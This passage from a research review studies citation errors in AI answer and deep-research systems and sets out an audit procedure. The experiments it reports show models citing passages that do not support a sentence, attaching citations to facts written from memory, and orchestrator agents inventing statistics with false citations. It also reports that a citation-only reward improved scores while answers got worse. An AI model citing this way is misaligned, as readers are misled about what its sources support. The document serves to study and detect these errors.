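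Nine of 13 is a small sample, and the results on the whole set of questions look less encouraging. Strengthening the components produced more correct citations in the relevant runs but also slightly more spurious ones in the distractor runs, and weakening them reduced both. The adjustment seems mostly to change how often the model cites, with little effect on how well it tells a good source from a bad one.

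The gains were much smaller on harder questions. Van Dort and Heuss applied the same adjustment to 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, a test in which the model must combine facts from more than one of several documents. They counted a citation as correct only if the model cited every document it needed and no others. The rate rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, so more than 97% of answers still lacked a correct set of citations. The model gave both a correct answer and correct citations in four cases before the adjustment and in 124 at the best setting. The strict count excludes some reasonable attempts, such as answers that used the words "from Document 1" instead of a marker.

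The study covers one small model, and larger models could use better cues than matching names. The detailed patching used only short factual questions with the same sentence pattern. With a single document, the model only had to choose whether to cite it. A model writing an article also has to choose among many passages, at the end of sentences that may contain several claims.

### Phrases planted in unrelated passages

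*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025, the published version of their 2024 paper) tested the same suspicion by changing the retrieved passages and checking which ones the model cited. The researchers used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write from retrieved passages. The model first answered a question with citations. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, usually about four tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), into another passage and ran the model again. If the new answer cited the altered passage for that phrase, they took it as a sign of post-rationalization (answering from memory and citing afterwards).

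The researchers asked the model who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. It answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. They then added the actor's name after an unfinished sentence at the end of a passage about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. In its new answer, the model cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and required exactly one citation per sentence. In one case, the model first answered correctly that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing a passage from an article on Ledger. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the passage on Ledger was still in its input.

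The table shows how often each model cited the altered passage for the copied phrase or its sentence. The ranges for Qwen cover four sets of questions.

| Passage that received the phrase | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 12% | 2–11% |
| Retrieved for the question but not cited | 57% | 3–15% |
| Cited for something else in the answer | 55% | 11–20% |

The gap between the two columns doesn't show that Command R+ is worse, because the two studies tested the models differently. Command R+ could add a citation without giving up the correct ones, whereas Qwen had to replace one. Wallat and colleagues also left out cases in which the new answer no longer contained the copied phrase, while Khan and Bhuyan included every case. Counting the omitted cases would lower Wallat and colleagues' figures to 9%, 39% and 35%.

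The interpretation is also open to dispute. Once the phrase is in a passage, a model that cites the passage could be following the instruction to cite text that contains its answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check by hand how often it applies. Wallat and colleagues tried to rule it out by giving Command R+ only the altered passage. The model produced the original phrase again in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 41% when it had all the passages it had originally cited. Most altered passages therefore seem not to have contained enough information for the answer. But this check is noisy, because the model often failed to repeat its answer even with all of its original sources.

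A model can cite a passage that doesn't support a sentence because the two share a few words. Such partial matches occur naturally in real search results, for example when a page mentions an actor's name in a list.

Khan and Bhuyan also replaced one of the five passages with one from a different question, without planting any matching words in it. Four models cited the foreign passage for the sentence in only 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%. These models almost never picked a completely unrelated passage to support a sentence they were already going to write. The LK-99 error differs because the model wrote a new sentence to use the unrelated page. Khan and Bhuyan's count would miss such a sentence, since it only tracked sentences from the original answer.

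Three of the four models were search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers. This training did not reduce the problem, which is unsurprising because the rewards don't depend on whether the model cites the right passage. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, and the only statistically clear difference was an increase of three points for one agent on one set of questions.

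### Remembered facts with a citation attached

Abbas and colleagues tested more directly whether a statement comes from the passages or from the model's parametric knowledge. They found a number that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it everywhere in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the false number, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original number, it had used its parametric knowledge.

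In one example, the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* was changed to 1952 in the passages. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1977 and cited three passages for the sentence. In another example, the passages gave 1967 as the year of the first iPhone, and the model reported that date.

The models took between 1.2% and 15.7% of the numbers from memory. In the Qwen family, the share rose from 1.2% in the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 13.3% in the one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share despite being smaller than that Qwen model, so the family matters as well as the size. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the remembered numbers had a citation, about the same as for numbers from the passages, so a reader can't tell the two apart by checking for a citation.

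How often a model relied on memory depended on how Abbas and colleagues altered the passages. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 4.6% of cases when the false year was two to five years from the true one, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the lower figure is probably closer to what happens with ordinary sources. In their first version of the test, the researchers changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics". When they corrected this, most of the rates fell by roughly half.

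These remembered numbers contradict the cited passages only because the researchers edited the passages. In normal use, the passage would usually contain the same number, and the citation would be correct but unfaithful, because the model wrote the number from memory. A model that writes from memory produces an irrelevant citation when no retrieved passage contains the fact and it still has to cite something. None of these experiments measures how often that happens in articles. In van Dort and Heuss's distractor runs, the document lacked the answer, but the instructions allowed the model to omit the citation. Systems that write articles usually ask for a citation after every sentence, which seems likely to make irrelevant citations more common.

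Evidence on the largest current models is indirect. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, reports that leading models without added checks gave answers closer to the reference answers than more constrained systems did, but drew on what they had learned in training instead of the retrieved documents. A model can also go beyond its documents by making a bad inference, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that alters the documents. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet failed to report the source as written for about one in three formal-sounding documents that made a conflicting claim. That test measured reporting, not citation, and Claude often treated such documents as parody or as a thought experiment when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, by contrast, large models always followed the document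 when told to use nothing else.

The rise within the Qwen family suggests that larger models might cite more remembered facts, but Abbas and colleagues tested nothing above 14 billion parameters. They explain that closed models don't expose the word probabilities their method needs, but only their attempt to detect remembered facts automatically requires those probabilities. Anyone who can edit the passages and rerun the model could therefore repeat the substitution test on the leading models of 2026.

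## At which step of a research system do the errors enter, and what reduces them?

In most of the experiments described so far, a single model received its sources directly. In a deep research system, the model that writes the report often works from other models' notes instead of the sources themselves, so errors can enter before it starts writing.

### How text passes from page to report

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* examines the three open-source systems that ranked highest in May 2026 on DeepResearch Bench, a test of research reports: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. All three divide the work similarly. A searcher finds pages and shortens them by copying out snippets or writing summaries. A researcher reads this material and writes a note on one part of the question. An orchestrator assigns the work, turns the notes into a report, and edits it. MS-Agent adds a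 reporter that drafts the chapters before the orchestrator edits them.

Most agents compress what they receive, so the wording can change at each hand-off. Citations can also get lost, because each agent has to copy them. In AI-Q, each researcher numbers its own sources, so source 2 in one note may be a different page from source 2 in the next. MS-Agent's agents cite internal notes by codes such as "02e74b", and some of these codes end up in the final report, where readers can't interpret them. TrajectoryKit's researchers return text without citation markers, so the orchestrator has to match sentences to pages.

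The table follows one fact about the invented Ostrey Bridge through three hand-offs.

| Stage | Text | Cited page |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher's snippet | In 1979, about 900 lorries a day crossed the Ostrey Bridge. | Traffic survey |
| Researcher's note | About 900 lorries a day used the bridge in 1979. The city closed it to lorries in 1988. | Traffic survey for the first sentence, history page for the second |
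| Orchestrator's draft | The bridge, which once carried about 900 lorries a day, closed to them in 1988. | History page |
| Final report | The 1988 closure forced about 900 lorries a day onto other roads. | History page |

The researcher's note is correct, and each sentence cites the right page. The orchestrator then merges the two sentences, dropping the year of the count and the citation to the survey. The draft is still true, but it now cites only the history page, which mentions the closure but doesn't give the count. In the last edit, the orchestrator presents the nine-year-old count as an effect of the closure.

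### Testing each agent against its own input

To find where such errors begin, the researchers behind *Who is the Agent to Blame?* compare each agent's output with what that agent received, not with the original pages. They assume that the input is correct, so an agent isn't blamed for repeating someone else's mistake. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, checks one sentence at a time:

1. It copies out every passage in the input that supports the sentence. If these passages together don't fully support it, the label is "hallucination".
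2. It sets aside any passages that had no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the label is "uncited input reliance".
3. If the sentence itself has no citation, the label is "uncited output".
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations also appear with the sentence. If these aren't enough to support it, the label is "insufficient citations".

The test stops at the first failure, so each sentence gets at most one label. The draft sentence about the Ostrey Bridge would get the label "insufficient citations", because it doesn't cite the survey. The final version would count as a hallucination, because the note doesn't establish that 900 lorries a day still used the bridge in 1988. The missing survey citation would go unrecorded.

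The judge uses a simpler test for snippets, deciding only whether the full page supports each one. A snippet can fail even if the searcher copied it exactly, because the omitted context may change its meaning.

The researchers ran the three systems on 20 English questions from DeepResearch Bench and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question.

| System | Agent and output | Model | Share with a mistake |
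|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, snippets | Tavily search service | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries of several pages | Tavily search service | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, snippets | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries of single pages | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
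| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries of single pages | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

The gap between AI-Q's searcher's error rates for copied text (3.8%) and reworded text (62.0%) overstates the risk of rewording, because copied text has few ways to go wrong. MS-Agent's summaries are a better comparison because they also reword their sources. GPT-5 nano, the small model that writes them, made almost no mistakes when it summarised one page at a time, so combining several pages seems to be the harder task. The choice of model also matters, since TrajectoryKit's single-page summaries had far more mistakes than MS-Agent's.

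For the human check, two graduate students from a group of four labelled each of 50 AI-Q sentences, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well (0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The automatic labels matched the final human ones in 76% of cases. That is enough to separate rates of 4% and 62%, but not to rank agents that are a few points apart. No one checked the labels for the other two systems. The judge is also lenient, because it is instructed to treat a statement as fully supported if "most information" in it comes from the documents, so a sentence with one wrong date might pass.

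### Which mistakes reach the reader

An agent's mistakes do no harm if the report never uses them, so the researchers also took sentences in the final reports that their cited pages failed to support and traced them backwards. They first checked whether the orchestrator had reproduced its input faithfully. If it had, they checked the agent that wrote the supporting passage, and continued back until they found a mistake or reached a web page.

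In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began at the orchestrator, 14.8% at a researcher and 0.4% at the searcher. The orchestrator makes mistakes less than half as often as the researcher, but it handles every sentence in the report. In MS-Agent, 52.6% of errors began at the orchestrator and the rest at the reporter. In TrajectoryKit, all errors began at the orchestrator.

These shares partly reflect the order of the search. If a researcher and the orchestrator both distorted the same fact, the search would stop at the orchestrator without checking the researcher. The rules also attribute an error to the orchestrator if it uses a note that has no citation, even if the researcher lost the citation. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors that a perfect orchestrator would have avoided or refused to pass on, and earlier agents may have contributed to some of them.

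About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and the rest were faults in the citations. In TrajectoryKit, 95% were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a page that didn't contain it. The researchers suspect that TrajectoryKit's model explains the difference, since it uses the small gpt-oss-20b throughout, while the other two systems use much stronger models for their orchestrators. They did not test this by swapping the models.

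Some errors pass through several agents even though the later agents make no new mistakes. In one AI-Q run, a researcher agent invented a procedure for scheduling changes in the size of a computer cluster, including commands that don't appear in the official documentation it cited. The orchestrator condensed this into a vague sentence about "scheduled bounds" and kept the citation. The sentence is faithful to the researcher's note, but it omits the false commands, so a reader has fewer details to check against the source.

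### How the four labels relate to the three error types

| Label | Possible error types | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Improper inferential linking or inaccurate paraphrasing | Whether the agent drew a conclusion, changed a detail or added a new fact |
| Insufficient citations | Sometimes citing an irrelevant source | Whether the cited page covers part of the sentence or none of it |
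| Uncited input reliance | Sometimes citing an irrelevant source | Whether the attached page has anything to do with the uncited material |
| Uncited output | None, because there is no citation | Whether a reader would have needed one |

One sentence labeled as having insufficient citations reports that the accounting firm PwC will invest $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release gives the investment but not the percentage, which came from other pages. The press release is still relevant, so the label doesn't imply that a citation is irrelevant. The label also can't be used to find surplus citations, because a sentence with all the citations it needs passes even if it also cites an unrelated page.

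Improper linking is probably more common than these results suggest. The judge tests only sentences that it classifies as needing a citation, and its instructions exempt conclusions and inferences drawn from earlier text in the report. It could skip a sentence that joins two correctly cited facts with an unwarranted "therefore".

### Two small changes to AI-Q

Based on these results, the study tested two separate changes to AI-Q on all 50 English questions in DeepResearch Bench. The first gave the orchestrator the raw snippets from the pages that AI-Q's researcher agents had cited, instead of the agents' notes. The second added one instruction to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

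| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points without affecting quality, but the standard errors of the recall figures are three to four points, so the gains could be due to chance. The larger rise in precision from using snippets is somewhat more convincing.

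The added instruction mostly affected missing citations. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but all citation faults together fell only from 70% to 60%. The orchestrator apparently began to cite sentences that it would otherwise have left uncited, but didn't always include every source they needed. Hallucinations rose as a share of its errors, as expected if the instruction did little to prevent them. In the earlier experiment on smoothing, full documents plus calibration instructions had a much larger effect, but that prompt directly addressed unwarranted conclusions.

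### Choosing quotations before writing

Another approach is to have the model select exact words from the sources first and write only from those. *LAQuer* (2025) describes a 2024 method of this kind, which marks relevant spans in the sources and then restricts the writing to them. Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Ai2 Scholar QA*, apply the idea to questions about scientific papers:

1. The system searches for papers and keeps the 50 passages that best match the question.
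2. A model reads the passages from one paper at a time, together with the abstract, and copies out the quotes that help to answer the question. If it finds none, it drops the paper.
3. The model outlines the answer and assigns quotes to each section.
4. It writes the sections in order, using the quotes assigned to each one and the abstracts of any papers cited within them.

A reader can click on a citation to see the quotes. The best recent measurement is in *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compared research systems on a set of scientific questions. Scholar QA had the highest citation precision (92.4%) and recall (81.2%) of the systems listed. OpenAI Deep Research had a precision of 77.4% and a recall of 43.1%. The systems use different models and search tools, so the quotes may explain only part of the difference.

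The second step removes most irrelevant sources, because a page with nothing to quote isn't passed to the writer. It should also make altered dates and numbers less likely, since the writer receives the original wording without the rest of the page. It doesn't prevent improper linking, because a model can still join two accurate quotes with an unsupported conclusion. A short quote may even make overstatement more likely if it leaves out a qualification in the next sentence.

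Strictly limiting the model to quotes also has a drawback. Singh and colleagues tried this at first, but when the search found little relevant material, the system discussed the quotes it had instead of answering the question. They now let the model write from its parametric knowledge in such cases and label the text "LLM Memory". Doing so is more honest than citing an unrelated paper, although the reader has no source to check. Among 383 neutral or negative comments from users, wrong or missing references were still the second most common complaint.

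*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) forbids paraphrase, so the answer consists only of passages copied from papers. This prevents inaccurate paraphrasing as long as the copying is exact, but the model can still choose an irrelevant passage or take one out of context. The reader also has to synthesize the passages.

The order of the steps matters because a quote chosen after a sentence is written doesn't constrain that sentence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 222 medical questions. Each model wrote a claim from clinical guidelines and then attached an exact quote. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotes for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

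Most of Claude's quotes supported part of the claim, and the missing support was often elsewhere in the guidelines. When the researchers searched the sections Claude had read for better quotes, the supported share rose to 85.1%. At least 48 percentage points of the shortfall therefore came from the choice of quote, not from a false claim. A reader who relied on the quotes alone could not have known this.

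### Training models to cite individual sentences

Prompts and procedures leave the model itself unchanged. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to cite the exact source sentences behind each sentence it writes. The model must also label how it used them: as a quotation (which includes close paraphrase), a compression of information from one or more sentences, or an inference. An auditor could use these labels to go straight to the inferences and look for improper linking.

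Training had two stages. In the first, the model imitated 12,540 answers with such citations, which GPT-4o had annotated and people had checked. In the second, it wrote its own answers and received a reward for resembling a reference answer and for giving the same citations. The citation score was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

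A citation counted as correct only if its document, sentence and label all matched the reference. The model's F1 rose from 32.5% to 50.5% after the first stage of training and to 51.2% after the second. Of the 14 models without this training, GLM-4.5 did best at 44.6%, and GPT-5 scored 17.9%. The comparison favours the trained model because it had learned how this dataset assigns labels. Citing a different but equally good source sentence would also count as an error.

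Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding only the citations. F1 rose to 60.3%, but the answers became much less similar to the reference answers, so a model can apparently improve its citations while writing worse answers. Across the models tested, quotation was much easier to get right than compression or inference. Such training should therefore be most useful against citations to the wrong page and least reliable against unsupported conclusions.

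Zhu and colleagues trained the same base model to write full research reports. After a short stage of imitation, the model learned from a reward with four parts:

> reward = 0.5 × content + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citation quality + 0.1 × use of search

Citation precision rose from 83.9% to 91.5% between the end of the imitation stage and the end of training, and recall rose from 61.4% to 72.2%. Nearly all the gain in recall came in the first half of that period. The citation reward probably contributed, but the model was also learning to search and to cover the question better. The researchers did not report how it would have cited without that reward.

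Better citation scores don't guarantee sounder conclusions. DR Tulu, which was trained with a similar reward, had a citation precision of about 90% in Zhu and colleagues' comparison. Yet Singha Roy and colleagues found material smoothing in more than half of its main conclusions. Rewarding individual citations doesn't train the model to include contrary findings from other pages.

Both methods change how a model learns to write. Van Dort and Heuss steered a model's internal components, which mainly changed how often it cited sources.

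### Checking and revising the draft

A system can also correct the text after writing it. The simplest version adds citations to a finished draft, though neither this nor citing during writing repairs a sentence that no source supports. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B. On a fact-checking dataset, citing during writing was more accurate (94% against 75%) but found far fewer of the expected sources (27% against 74%). On a set of longer answers, adding citations afterwards was better on both measures.

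*SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that does change the sentences. A model compares each sentence in a fact-checking article with a summary of the page it cites. If they don't match, the model rewrites the sentence, finds a better citation or deletes the sentence. An entailment program then looks for evidence for any uncited sentences and removes redundant citations. In principle, this can correct all three errors. But because the model checks against a summary, a wrong date in the summary can remain in the article.

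*FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of measured gains. It trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write an answer, label each faulty citation and then write a corrected answer. On questions answerable from Wikipedia, citation F1 rose from 77.4% in the first attempt to 84.7% in the correction. The corrected answers also contained more of the expected facts, so the model didn't improve its score merely by deleting difficult sentences.

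Their labels again differ from the three error types. "Irrelevance" means that the source supports the sentence but has nothing to do with the user's question. "Mismatch" covers any citation that doesn't support its sentence, whatever the reason, so the results don't show whether the model was better at correcting dates or removing unwarranted conclusions. The gain was also measured on a small, older model, and stronger models may have fewer errors to correct.

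Small audits better show what a careful check can find. *ScientistCrew* (2026) reports an audit of a paper written by an earlier version of the same AI system. All nine references existed, but one was dated 2018 instead of 2011. The paper also misdescribed one cited method, credited a survey with a classification the survey didn't use, and presented hypotheses as findings. None of these faults affected the paper's own results, so a program that checked only its numbers would have missed them.

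Before publication, every quantitative claim that *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) drew from five outside sources had to be backed by an exact quote. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed. One contradicted its source, and four were broader than the evidence. All five could be corrected, which suggests that matching claims to quotes can expose overstatement if the checker compares scope as well as wording.

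Some repairs raise a system's score without making its citations more accurate. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that looks for sources an article mentions but never formally cites, and adds their citations at the end of the text. This raises measured recall, but the researchers acknowledge that the step doesn't check whether any source supports a sentence.

The timing of the check also matters. In *VeriTrace* (2026), a verifier compares each finding with its quotes and corrects it before other agents can use it. A check at this point could have caught the invented cluster commands while they were still visible, but not the errors that the orchestrator adds later, which made up most of the errors in AI-Q's reports. A check on the finished report covers those, but every further edit can introduce new ones, and *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) finds deep research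 agents unreliable at revising a report over several rounds. The safest final check therefore comes after the last edit and compares the report with the original pages.

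## How can an auditor recognise each error type by hand?

An auditor needs the article, the pages it cites and a fixed order of questions. The order matters because one sentence can contain several errors, and auditors who ask the questions in different orders may label it differently. Several research teams have published instructions for the people who judge citations in their studies. They cover most of the work that comes before choosing one of the three error types, though they don't use those types.

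### Choosing the sentences

The auditor first lists every sentence in the articles and uses random numbers to pick which to read. Picking sentences that look doubtful will turn up errors, but it won't show how common they are. Reading from the top until time runs out is also misleading. In the answers that Chen and colleagues studied, the last sentence was almost twice as likely to be unsupported as the others.

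The sample should include sentences that checking software has passed, which Shao and colleagues' audit left out. An auditor can sample the flagged and passed sentences separately, then weight each result by the size of its group. Suppose a program has flagged 150 of 1,000 sentences. The auditor reads 50 flagged sentences and finds 30 unsupported (60%), then reads 50 passed sentences and finds three unsupported (6%). The estimate for all 1,000 is:

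> 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 6% = 9.0% + 5.1% = 14.1%

In this example, more than a third of the unsupported sentences are ones that the software passed.

### Does the sentence need a citation?

Some sentences don't have to come from a source. In CiteEval, Xu and colleagues had annotators read all the retrieved passages and assign each sentence of an answer to one of four origins.

| Origin | What it covers | Example |
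|---|---|---|
| Retrieved sources | Anything that the passages support, fully or partly | The length of a bridge, when a passage gives it |
| The user | A restatement of the question that adds no facts | A remark that the user is asking about Newton's first law |
| The response itself | A conclusion from earlier sentences in the same answer | The calories in an Oreo without its filling, worked out from earlier figures |
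| Stored knowledge | Facts found in none of the other three, and phrases that only connect or introduce | The chemical formula of phenol, when the passages give only its molar mass |

A sentence that contains any retrieved material counts as retrieved. Xu and colleagues rate citations only for retrieved sentences, because a model can't cite a passage that it doesn't have. That is reasonable, but readers still have no source for checking other claims, such as the formula of phenol. An outside auditor usually can't tell which sentences are retrieved, since most systems don't show the passages that they retrieved but did not cite.

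Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, gave their annotators a simpler rule. Every statement about the external world needs a citation, even "The sky is blue". So does a statement of how many breaths LeBron James took in February 2023, because Liu and colleagues reason that it could be checked even though probably nobody knows the number. Questions, commands and statements of the speaker's own beliefs don't need a citation. This is the better rule for articles, with an exception for sentences that only restate or calculate from earlier ones.

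Under the exception, the missing citation is not an error, but the auditor still has to check the reasoning. An article might cite two facts correctly and then conclude, without a citation, that one caused the other. The auditor should check that conclusion against the pages cited for the two facts. Similarly, the auditor should check a summary at the top of an article against the pages cited in the body.

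### Splitting the sentence into claims

Before opening any source, the auditor writes out the full meaning of the sentence, replacing words such as "it" or "that year" with what they refer to. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source from their annotators at this stage, having found that this kept them strict. Annotators who can see the source may use it to fill gaps in an unclear sentence. In one of their examples, a user asks how many championships Michael Jordan won, and the system answers that "it is the best team in the NBA". The annotator should mark this answer as unclear instead of guessing which team "it" refers to.

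Unclear sentences also make results less consistent. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a checking program agreed 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim. Agreement rose to 75% without the claims from one system, which were often hard to interpret.

Next, the auditor lists the sentence's claims separately to see which ones the cited passage supports. Xu and colleagues discuss a sentence about two devices that connect computers. It describes a hub as repeating everything it receives, "whereas a switch is a more intelligent device" that can direct traffic. The cited passage supports only the claim about the hub.

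A connection between two facts needs its own entry in the list of claims. "The bridge closed because inspectors found cracks" contains three claims: the bridge closed, inspectors found cracks, and the cracks were why it closed. An auditor who lists only the first two can confirm both and still miss an improper link between them.

### Opening the pages and finding the passage

The auditor opens every page that the sentence cites. The right version is the one that existed when the model read it. If the page has changed since then, the Wayback Machine may have a copy from close to that date. A search engine snippet is not a substitute for the page. The checking instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), written for a model that judges research reports, also exclude snippets from the evidence.

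If a cited page won't open, the auditor should look for an archived copy and then search for the page's title. If both fail, the auditor should record that the citation could not be checked. Liu and colleagues gave their annotators a separate answer for this, "Article Not Accessible", and *CompareDR* warns that failing to obtain a page does not count as a contradiction. The auditor should leave these citations out of the error rate but report how many there were.

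A different page that confirms the fact doesn't repair the citation, although the auditor can record separately that the sentence is true.

The auditor should also check that the title on the page matches the title in the reference. *How Are Citations Wrong?* describes a paper on moth mating that thousands of unrelated studies, including one on electronic devices, appeared to cite because of a fault in the system that connects identifiers to articles. Such a fault still sends readers to the wrong page, but an editor can fix it by replacing the link and keeping the source.

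On each page, the auditor looks for the passage closest to each claim. Searching for names and numbers is quickest, but they may appear in a different form, such as "the early thirties" for 1931 or a length in feet instead of metres. If a search finds nothing, the auditor should try synonyms and then read the page, including its tables and captions, before deciding that the claim isn't there. If a search finds a match, the auditor should also read the lines around it, which may contain a condition or refer to a different event.

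The auditor then copies out the shortest set of sentences that supports the claim. Liu et al. and Chen et al. both required this, and Chen et al.'s annotators also highlighted the unsupported part of any partially supported sentence. Copying out the evidence makes it harder to approve a claim on a general impression and lets a second auditor see the reason for the verdict.

An auditor may need specialist knowledge to check a specialist source. During a trial for *DeepFact* (2026), annotators with doctoral-level training worked more slowly and made more errors when a report fell just outside their own speciality. They were checking claims against the whole research literature, which is harder than checking them against one cited page. Even so, an auditor who can't follow a source should set the sentence aside for someone who can. In their guide, Rashkin and colleagues tell annotators to flag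 such cases instead of judging them.

### The decision tree

The auditor asks the following questions in order.

| Step | Question | Asked about | Verdict if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the page open? | Each cited page | Could not be checked |
| 2 | Does the page deal with this subject at all? | Each cited page | Citing an irrelevant source |
| 3 | Do the pages state this fact, with the same date, number, name, event and qualification? | Each fact | Inaccurate paraphrasing if they give a different version; added fact if they give none |
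| 4 | Do the pages state the connection or conclusion, or does it necessarily follow from what they state? | Each connection or conclusion | Improper inferential linking |

If every answer is yes, the pages support the sentence. When a sentence has several citations, the auditor asks the first two questions about each page separately, then treats the remaining pages as one text. A citation to an irrelevant page is still faulty, even if another cited page supports the sentence. If one page doesn't open and the others lack a fact, the auditor can't check that fact, because the missing page may contain it.

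For step 2, a page deals with the subject if the writer could have taken any part of the sentence from it. This test is generous, so most doubtful cases are left to the later steps. The page on Hawaiian religion passes, since STORM took half its sentence about Lahaina from it, but the guide to *Battlefield 2042* fails. The page must also concern the same person or event. In one example from Rashkin and colleagues' guide, the sentence names the venue of the Hero golf challenge, but the source passage refers only to "the event". Their annotators had to flag this example because they saw only a short passage. An auditor with the whole page can usually tell from its title which person or event it concerns.

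At step 3, the auditor has to separate changed facts, which differ from what the page says, from added facts, which the page doesn't mention. In another of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a sentence credits six basketball players with four awards each, but the source gives four awards to two of them and three to the others. All six names and the number four are on the page, so searching for them would seem to confirm the sentence. An example of an added fact in the same guide is a sentence that dates the opening of the New York subway to "late 1904". The source gives only the year, so it doesn't support the word "late", even if it is correct.

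Added facts need their own label because Shao and colleagues have no category for them. An auditor who counts them as improper linking will make that error look more common than it is. The label applies only when the claim isn't inferred from anything on the page. STORM's words "in Lahaina" apply a general description to one town, so they belong at step 4.

At step 4, arithmetic and strict deductions pass if the quantities are comparable. *CompareDR* allows several sources to support a claim jointly but tells the judge not to "infer missing premises". If a conclusion depends on the auditor's own knowledge of the subject, the cited pages don't establish it.

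Some claims, such as the comparison between LK-99 and a video game, fail at both step 2 and step 4. The auditor should record the first failure as the main label and note the other. This rule gives the label that Shao and colleagues chose, but it slightly skews the main labels towards irrelevant sources and away from improper links, so the auditor should report both counts.

### Wording that deserves a closer look

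Certain words tend to accompany each type of error. The lists below come from the examples in earlier sections, not from a count of how often each word accompanies an error.

| Error | Wording to check | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Improper inferential linking | "because", "therefore", "led to", "despite", "still", "highlighting" | The word may be the only place where the connection appears. |
| Improper inferential linking | "the first", "the only", "more than any other", "experts agree" | The source may cover one case and not the alternatives. |
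| Inaccurate paraphrasing | A date next to "completed", "founded", "launched" or "opened" | The source may attach the date to another stage. |
| Inaccurate paraphrasing | "now", "last year", a percentage with no group, a total with no "about" | The model may have lost the date, the group or the qualification. |
| Citing an irrelevant source | "comparisons have been drawn", "similar to", "as seen in" | The model may be making room for an unrelated page. |
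| Citing an irrelevant source | A common personal name, or a very broad statement with many citations | The page may share only a name or a general theme. |

*How Are Citations Wrong?* gives an example of the last kind from the scientific literature. A sentence about the effects of science and technology on human health cites, among many other works, a study of concrete made from fly ash. The sentence is so broad that almost any paper about technology would fit it.

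Words such as "because" can help an auditor find sentences to check, but they don't show whether a sentence is wrong. The cited page may state the cause that "because" introduces, while an ordinary verb can imply a cause that no page mentions. An auditor who opens sources only for sentences containing words from a list will miss errors in plainer wording, and the measured error rate will depend on which words are on the list.

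### A worked example

The paragraph below is about an invented lighthouse. The letters refer to invented pages.

> The port authority made the Tessel Point lighthouse six metres taller in 1902 because captains complained about its visibility (A). Keepers first lit its electric lamp in March 1936 (B). In 1974, the port authority replaced the last resident keeper, Ivo Marsh, with an automatic timer (C, D). Marsh later published a memoir (E). A storm broke two panes of the lantern in 1989 (F). In a 2019 questionnaire, 62% of residents wanted the lamp relit, which persuaded the council to pay for repairs in 2021 (G, H).

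| Page | Closest passage |
|---|---|
| A: port history | Captains complained that they could not see the light in fog, so the port authority raised the lighthouse from 24 to 30 metres in 1902. |
| B: museum website | Engineers installed the electric lamp in March 1936, and keepers first lit it in May 1937. |
| C: local newspaper | Ivo Marsh, the last resident keeper at Tessel Point, left the lighthouse in 1974. |
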